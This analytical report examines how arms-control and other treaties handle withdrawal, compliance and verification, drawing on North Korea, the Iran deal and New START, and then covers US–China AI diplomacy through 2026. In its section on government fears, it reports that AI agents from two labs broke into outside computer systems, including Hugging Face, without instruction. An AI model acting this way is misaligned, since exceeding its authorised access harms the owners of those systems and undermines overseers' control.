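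North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and early the next year the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and what it considered unfair treatment by the IAEA. It then opened talks with the United States, and on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, it suspended its withdrawal.

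The notice period worked well in this first crisis because it gave the two governments a deadline and time to talk. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. But it had also learned that threatening to leave could bring rewards. Helfer describes other states that have used exit this way, including the United States, which left two UN agencies in the 1970s and 1980s and rejoined after they changed.

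The 1994 agreement collapsed in late 2002. The United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea argued that it had used up nearly all of its notice period in 1993, so it did not need to give new notice.

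North Korea's argument that it could pause its notice of withdrawal and restart it a decade later, with only one day left to run, was weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but it does not mention pausing one. A notice period exists to give other countries time to respond, and one day was too short for that. Some states, including the United States, have therefore treated North Korea as a party that is violating the NPT. The treaty's members avoided settling the question. At a meeting in 2003, the chair took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that members would not have to decide whether to display it.

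The legal dispute made little practical difference. A new notice given on 10 January would have run out on 10 April 2003, and North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006. The other countries had 45 months to respond, far longer than the treaty's three-month notice period. On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, partly because China opposed them. A longer notice period would not have helped unless the great powers had agreed on how to use it.

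North Korea eventually faced heavy sanctions and isolation, but by then it had the bomb. In 2009 the Security Council tried to discourage future withdrawals by affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and by encouraging countries that export nuclear equipment to require its return if the buyer withdraws. Huysmans and Crombez describe an older precedent from 1885, when the Latin Monetary Union, a European currency union, adopted a rule that a country leaving the union had to buy back its silver from the other members.

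### Snapback and the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection, and the others promised to lift sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium to only 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power reactors, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. A bomb usually needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Under the deal, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough for a bomb, up from two or three months before.

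Many of the limits had end dates. The main limits on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last about ten years, and those on enrichment level and stockpile were to last fifteen. The end dates helped Iran's leaders defend the deal, because they could say the country would eventually be treated like any other NPT member. American critics objected that the deal only postponed the danger.

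The other governments also needed a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Normally the Security Council would have to vote for new sanctions, and Russia or China could veto them. The negotiators reversed the vote with a procedure known as snapback:

1. A government taking part in the deal tells the Security Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its promises.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
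3. If the resolution does not pass, whether because of a veto or for lack of votes, the old sanctions return automatically.

Britain, France or the United States could therefore start snapback and then veto any attempt to stop it. Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran from the old sanctions, but only until 18 October 2025, when the Council's resolution on the deal was due to end. Using snapback would probably end the agreement it was meant to protect, because Iran had said in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its promises.

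The United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, but President Trump objected that the limits had end dates and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The deal had no withdrawal clause, and Washington regarded it as a political commitment, so the United States owed no notice. It gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran before American sanctions returned. European governments tried to protect that trade, with little success, because most large companies cared more about access to the American market and banks. Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

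Iran kept to the limits for about another year, hoping the Europeans would make up for the lost trade. From mid-2019 it exceeded the limits in steps that it said it could reverse. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

By leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States lost the use of snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. It tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the Security Council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and most countries ignored the American claim that the sanctions had returned.

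In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, Iran restricted the inspectors' work. Britain, France and Germany, whose right to use snapback was about to expire, triggered it on 28 August. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides could not agree on terms. On 19 September only four members of the Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, too few to pass the resolution even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

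Iran, Russia and China rejected the result as legally void, and in October they declared that the Council's resolution had expired. Snapback could restore the sanctions without the votes of Russia and China, but it could not make the two countries enforce them. In November, after the IAEA's board demanded information about the enriched uranium, Iran ended a two-month-old agreement to restore inspections. At the end of 2025, the inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was.

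The October deadline may have made matters worse, because the Europeans had to act on their threat of sanctions within weeks or lose it. Without the deadline, they could have kept the threat in reserve while they bargained over inspections. But they had offered to extend the deadline, and Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years, so the date was probably not the main reason the deal ended.

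### New START runs out

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data on their forces twice a year. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full extension in February 2021, days before the treaty would have expired. After that, only a new agreement could have prolonged the limits.

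Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia announced it was suspending the treaty. It objected to American support for Ukraine, accused the United States of breaking the treaty by the way it converted some bombers and submarine launchers, and argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

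Russia could not rely on Article 57 of the Vienna Convention to suspend New START, because the treaty had no suspension clause and the United States did not consent. The convention also lets a state suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side or a fundamental change of circumstances. The United States denied any such breach and called the suspension legally invalid. The argument about changed circumstances was also weak, since Russia's own invasion of Ukraine had done the most to change them. But no court had the power to decide whether the suspension was legal.

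Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal, which would have ended the whole treaty after three months. Suspending the treaty let Russia stop inspections and data exchanges immediately while still promising to respect the limits on warheads and missiles. Russia could also return without negotiating a new treaty, which gave it something to offer in later talks.

The United States responded with similar steps but also kept to the limits. In March 2023 it stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data. In June it stopped reporting the movements of its missiles and launchers and cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia complied again. Both countries could still count missile silos and submarines by satellite, but they could no longer check how many warheads each missile carried. An American government report on 2024 concluded that Russia might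 have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of the year, but without inspections the United States was less certain than it could have been.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally accepted. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

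No binding agreement replaced New START. The mutual restraint Lavrov described had no inspections or notice period, so either side could end it without warning. The 2021 extension gave the two governments five years to negotiate a successor, much longer than the two years' notice Japan gave before leaving the naval limits in 1936. They were divided over Ukraine for most of that time, and they also disagreed about who should take part. Trump wanted to include China, which had roughly 600 warheads and was building more quickly. China refused to join while the American and Russian arsenals were several times larger than its own.

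## What large samples and experiments show

The agreements in the earlier sections are unrepresentative, because historians tend to write about treaties that had dramatic effects or ended badly. Statistical studies cover far more treaties but in less detail. Laboratory games and survey experiments don't involve real governments, but they let researchers change one condition at a time.

### Do treaties work on average?

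The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by a team under Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year project that went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies measuring treaties' effects. The team pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones.

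The review covered treaties in six fields: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports a comparison of four design features in the other five fields: complaint procedures, enforcement, oversight and transparency. Only treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than the rest.

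Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them. In an interview with Nautilus, one of the review's authors suggested that groups of fewer than about five countries did best. Studies that looked for a change when countries signed a treaty found larger effects than those that looked for one at ratification, and those that looked for one at entry into force found none.

These results are averages over very different treaties. When the review finds no effect in a field, the treaties may have failed, or researchers may not have studied them well enough to tell. The review also leaves out agreements between only two countries, such as the ABM Treaty and New START. To compare outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the review converts them to Z-statistics, which depend on a study's sample size as well as the size of the effect. It is therefore a better guide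 to whether treaties work than to how much good they do.

Some of the findings fit the historical cases well. Five powers negotiated the Washington treaty, and three negotiated the partial test ban. The comprehensive test ban has never taken effect, yet nuclear testing almost stopped after countries signed it. The Montreal Protocol is an exception to two of the average results because it is an environmental treaty and every country joined it, but its trade bans fit the finding on enforcement.

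The review found no benefit from oversight and transparency on average, although Wasil and colleagues concluded from their case studies that verification is essential. One possible reason is that governments ask for inspectors when they expect cheating, so the treaties with the most oversight deal with the hardest problems. Another is that detecting cheating achieves little if nobody acts on it. Investigators showed that Syria was still using chemical weapons, but Russia shielded it at the UN.

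### Who joins a treaty

Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that join may be the ones that already meant to comply, so a treaty can look highly effective when it has done nothing. Suppose that 60 countries out of 100 plan to cut their pollution with or without a treaty and 40 do not. If 54 of the willing countries and four of the unwilling ones join a treaty that changes nobody's plans, 93 percent of its 58 members will cut their pollution, compared with 14 percent of the 42 countries outside.

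Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. In the review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them. If governments sign when their records are already getting worse, researchers could mistake the decline for an effect of the treaty.

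Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a country's wealth, but not for a government's private intentions. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection problem is serious but argues that a treaty can both attract willing governments and hold them to their promises. That seems right, because a government that is willing when it signs may be less willing ten years later, or lose office to one that never liked the treaty.

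The same problem affects the review's most useful result, the apparent benefit of enforcement. Governments that accept penalties for breaking a treaty probably expect to comply with it, so some of that benefit may come from the kind of government that accepts penalties rather than from the penalties themselves.

### Shallow commitments

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states usually keep their treaties even though punishment is rare. They concluded that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity to comply, and that advice and assistance work better than penalties.

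Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments can keep a good compliance record by signing treaties that require little of them. They imagined school orchestras that make no more mistakes than before after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, because they now play easier music. A school board member who doesn't notice the change in music decides that rehearsing is useless.

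Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent reduction. With the numbers they chose, even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a reduction of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

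They then found that few American arms agreements since 1945 were deep. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Its successor, SALT II, allowed both sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. START, signed in 1991, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty.

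Downs and colleagues also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the reduction in CFC emissions came before ratification. This is less convincing, since some of the early cuts may have anticipated the treaty and the parties later went much further. Any estimate of depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without the agreement, and Downs and colleagues admit theirs is crude.

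Downs and colleagues call the Washington Naval Treaty the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations, as their theory predicts. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000 for converted ships, and the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 percent over its announced size. Their most striking example, the battleship Yamato, was not a violation, because Japan began building it after the treaty expired. The other violations were small compared with the fleets the parties scrapped. The treaty therefore shows that a deep agreement can last for over a decade without formal penalties. Each navy knew that its rivals could start building again, and Downs and colleagues accept that this kind of informal retaliation can enforce a treaty.

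Trade supports their argument better. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless all members object. The option to retaliate may help explain why trade treaties did so well in Hoffman's review. A country can respond to a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, but it would gain nothing by abusing children because another government did.

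### Paying to avoid a disaster

Economists have used laboratory games to study how groups behave when they must share the cost of preventing a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, placed 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

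The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. They then chose, once and in secret, how many chips to buy. In one version they knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips. If everyone bought 15, each student ended up with €12.50, and if nobody bought any, each lost €4.

In the other versions, the students knew only a range, and the computer drew the threshold at random from that range after they had bought their chips. The theory behind the game predicts how wide the range can be before cooperation fails. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip within it reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R. That saves the buyer an average of 15/R euros, and the chip also earns the buyer €0.05. An expensive chip is therefore worth its price of €1 only if

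15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most 15.8. Below that width, a student who expects the others to do their share should do the same, so the game is an assurance problem. Above it, each student does better by leaving the cost to others, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Average group pledge | Average group purchase | Students who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided disaster |
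|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 147 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 151 | 154 | 80% | 4 for certain, 6 with a chance of 30 to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 151 | 117 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 154 | 113 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 158 | 77 | 18% | None for certain, 1 with a 7% chance |

The average threshold was 150 in every version, so only the students' knowledge of it changed. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make every group fail. Even with the widest range, the students could have guaranteed their safety by buying all 200 chips, which would have left each of them with €10. Instead they pledged more than students in the other versions and bought fewer chips. Most bought either none or the ten available at the cheap price. Shallow treaties follow much the same pattern of ambitious promises and inexpensive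 measures.

Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold for disaster is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A member who holds back even a small contribution brings the disaster on itself and the others. When the threshold is uncertain, a small contribution only slightly changes the odds, so the group needs some other penalty for members who do not contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg give the Montreal Protocol's trade bans as an example of such a penalty.

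Even when a threat is legible, officials may not know how much restraint would be enough to prevent disaster. In earlier experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect players' cooperation, but uncertainty about this threshold caused it to collapse. Governments may therefore be able to cooperate without knowing exactly how bad a disaster would be, provided they know roughly how close it is.

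A larger expected loss should still help. In the formula, doubling the loss from €15 to €30 would double the tolerable range to about 31.6 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, because they used the same loss in all five versions. Greater fear helped in a similar way in the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race.

Other games have produced similar results. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that every group that knew the threshold reached it, and that uncertainty generally made success less likely. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether better information partway through the game could help a group avoid disaster. In it, 240 people played in groups of six for ten rounds. At first,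 most groups knew only that they needed to pay a total of between $0 and $240 to prevent disaster. After five rounds, some learned that the figure was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, but it did not reliably prevent disaster.

Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where it is, than when they face only gradual harm.

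The historical agreements had no sharp threshold of this kind. In 1987 nobody could name an amount of CFCs that would suddenly ruin the ozone layer, and strontium-90 in milk had an official limit but no known point at which disaster would begin. Governments agreed anyway. Each tonne of CFCs avoided brought benefits, and the trade bans discouraged countries from staying outside the agreement. A known threshold can therefore support cooperation, but an agreement can work without one if restraint requires a small enough sacrifice or the penalties are strong enough.

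The games also leave out much of what makes diplomacy difficult. Barrett and Dannenberg ran each version with only ten groups, and their students played for small sums. The players were equally rich and knew the exact odds, whereas governments differ in wealth and argue about the odds. No player could gain power over the others by refusing to pay, as a state might in an arms race. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold harms cooperation, but the figure of 15.8 applies only to this game.

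### Backing down in public

A government that makes a concession has to explain it at home. In *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Quek and Johnston tested which explanations the Chinese public would accept. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, they randomly gave people different versions of a story about an imaginary conflict with Japan and compared their reactions, so differences in opinion came from the wording and not from the kind of person who heard it.

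Four approaches seemed to make it easier for leaders to back down: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting mediation by the United Nations, and stressing the economic cost of war. American military threats seemed to make the public more hostile and make it harder to back down.

Quek and Johnston's experiment provides more direct evidence on face-saving than the historical cases, because in a real crisis nobody can see how the public would have reacted to a different explanation. It also suggests that wording alone can help. Japan's negotiators at Washington wanted something more substantial, the freeze on fortifications, but Uchida's warning to the Privy Council about isolation was closer to the justifications tested in the experiment.

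The result for American threats is harder to reconcile with history. The Soviet and Syrian governments both gave in to military threats, although Kennedy also made a secret concession and Syria went on using chemical weapons. Both governments depended less on public approval than an elected government would. A threat may persuade a leader to concede but still anger the public, which would make the concession harder to defend later.

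Responses to an imaginary crisis are also limited evidence of how people would respond to a treaty, which a government must defend for years rather than days. The public may not be the most important audience. Opposition to Japan's naval limits grew first among naval officers, and Kennedy worried most about the military chiefs and the Senate. Quek and Johnston's experiment does not show how such groups would react.

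Asking people to consider the other side's point of view may not help much either. The University of Hong Kong summarises parallel experiments in China and the United States that found signs of the security dilemma in both publics. In this dilemma, steps that one country takes for its own defence look threatening to another. Considering the other side's perspective can also backfire, the experiments found, when people feel that their country's identity or goals are under threat.

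### American opinion on AI agreements

The closest test of support for an AI treaty is a survey on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave Americans a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for their views. Seventy-four percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of these weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was almost the same among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent), although overall support had fallen from 81 percent in 2024. The briefings make these answers better informed than those in an ordinary poll, but most voters would hear about a real treaty from politicians and the news.

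Support for international control of AI in general is less clear. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 percent gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. But 72 percent gave at least 6 to the importance of American leadership in AI, and 72 percent did so for their concern about Chinese leadership.

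The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an option, more than half picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may distrust every institution on the list. The question was also about who should run AI systems, and someone could want American companies to run them within limits set by a treaty.

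For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about 14 percent higher, while the odds of choosing a multinational partnership barely changed. People who cared more about oversight were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, by about 23 percent per point. These are correlations, so they do not show that making people worry more about AI would increase support for an agreement.

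Americans also seem willing to give up some competitive advantage for safety. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when told that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). That question was about American rules. An agreement that also restrained China might be more popular because it would protect the lead, or less popular because voters would doubt that China would comply.

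An older experiment gives reason to doubt that campaign messages would change many minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a study published in 2019 in which Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most messages had little effect on their views, but one led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

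All of these AI surveys questioned only Americans, so they don't show whether people in China would support the same terms. Even in the United States, public support doesn't guarantee a treaty, because thirty-four senators can block one that three-quarters of the public wants.

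## AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, dozens of countries have discussed the risks of advanced AI at summits, at the United Nations and in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The United States and China have also held direct talks. The larger forums have produced longer texts and far more signatures, but the direct talks involve the two countries whose companies build nearly all frontier AI.

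### Summits, a UN panel and a convention

| Forum | Who joined | What they promised | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | To study the risks of frontier AI together | Nothing |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, without China; 16 companies separately | Governments: to work on common thresholds for severe risk. Companies: to set their own | Nothing |
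| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Nothing |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation, much of it on access to AI and its economic benefits | Nothing |
| UN panel and dialogue, created in August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members can join the dialogue | A yearly scientific report and a yearly discussion | No limits on AI |
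| Council of Europe convention, opened for signature in September 2024 | European and other states; the United States signed on the first day | To keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Duties for states that ratify, once five have done so |

The Bletchley declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company could choose its own level, and no outside body could enforce its promises.

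Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have common thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the summit series, complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while catastrophic risk went from a central topic of the declarations to a marginal one. That fits the finding that treaties negotiated by large groups tend to achieve less, though the change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably mattered more.

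The UN panel resembles the scientific reviews under the Montreal Protocol, but the ozone scientists reported to governments that could tighten limits already in force, whereas governments have not agreed any limits on AI. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policy. The General Assembly restricted both the panel and the dialogue to civilian AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

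The Council of Europe convention is a binding treaty that needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. A party can leave on about three months' notice. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on unreleased systems. It therefore leaves out military AI and most development work before a model's release, the two areas of frontier AI that worry people most.

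### Rival groupings

The United States and China have also each gathered partners. The American grouping, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a declaration on securing the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel were early signatories, and India joined in February 2026. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies do not dominate.

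The groupings differ on who should have access to the technology. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as criticism of American export controls on chips, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Many developing countries probably share the concern. China and India had a similar objection to the ozone agreement, and stayed out until richer countries offered money and access to substitutes.

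At the same Security Council session, company leaders asked for shared rules, and some proposed slowing development. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The open forums give smaller countries a voice and have helped spread a common account of the risks. But they cannot restrain frontier development while the United States refuses, because it is the most important actor.

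### From Geneva to Lima

President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

The leaders achieved more when they met in Lima that November. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). A Chinese summary made the same point. Neither government gave up much, since neither is likely to want a machine to make that decision, and the agreement included no means of checking compliance.

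The statement also left out the steps before the decision, where software can influence a president by sorting the warnings he or she sees, even if a person gives the order. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is quoted as considering the statement an important point of agreement. But she found signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

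### A channel for incidents

Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The Chinese account, as reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges on trade and AI as "candid, in-depth and constructive" but did not address the proposal.

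China accepted within a week. Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and the two governments published their terms over the next two days. The two texts, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. Both create a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In the American text these are a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has "AI" in both places. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

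Trump's public position hardly changed. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Two days later, after the channel had been announced, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared warnings about AI to hoaxes and added, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

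By early October, Trump had also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). These positions are compatible if he objects to shared limits but not to shared warnings. They still gave Beijing reason to doubt how much the channel mattered to him.

### The Shenzhen understanding

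Bessent described larger ambitions for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies.

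The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

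The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target. The other two might allow it if a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved.

China's account of the meeting, published as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), records Xi's view that the countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Beijing may accept Bessent's version, since Chinese diplomats have called for weapons to remain under human control, but the published account does not commit China to it.

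| Meeting | In the published texts | In officials' remarks only |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | China: AI was among the subjects discussed | Bessent: each side should report serious incidents. Greer: chip controls were excluded |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Both: a dialogue and an incident channel. China: AI must stay under human control | Bessent, in November: the dialogue should cover testing before release |
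| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | China: guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

All of these are political commitments, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is keeping the Shenzhen understanding. A missile launched by an officer looks the same from a satellite as one launched by software. Inspectors would have to examine command systems, which are among the last things either military would open to a rival. Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection can reveal too much applies especially strongly here.

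### What each government fears

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. By late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into outside computer systems without being told to. According to KSL, the incidents led both parties in Congress to put growing pressure on the Trump administration. In a national poll taken on 17–20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good.

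The break-ins were easier to interpret than earlier warnings about AI because investigators could see what the agents had done and trace it to a particular company's systems. They were less useful for measuring how close a catastrophe might be. A break-in shows that an agent can escape its instructions, but it does not give officials a measurement comparable to the amount of strontium-90 in a litre of milk.

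Bessent's proposal for incident alerts closely matches this kind of danger, so the break-ins may well have prompted it, though no official has publicly said so. Stanciuc cites a report from earlier in September that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information.

The US government has since received a warning that the Chinese government may not be able to assess. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks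 to move to newer encryption faster, according to The Record.

Government mathematicians can check a cryptographic weakness of this kind for themselves, which makes it unusually easy to act on. But the announcement came after the Shenzhen meeting, and no public evidence links the findings to either agreement with China. The discovery might also make cooperation harder, because officials may see it as a chance to break a rival's codes as well as a danger.

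Chinese officials talk more about war and political control. A 2021 Chinese position paper, cited by Lonergan, warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. She adds that Beijing treats AI as a question of the Communist Party's own security. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield. He cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

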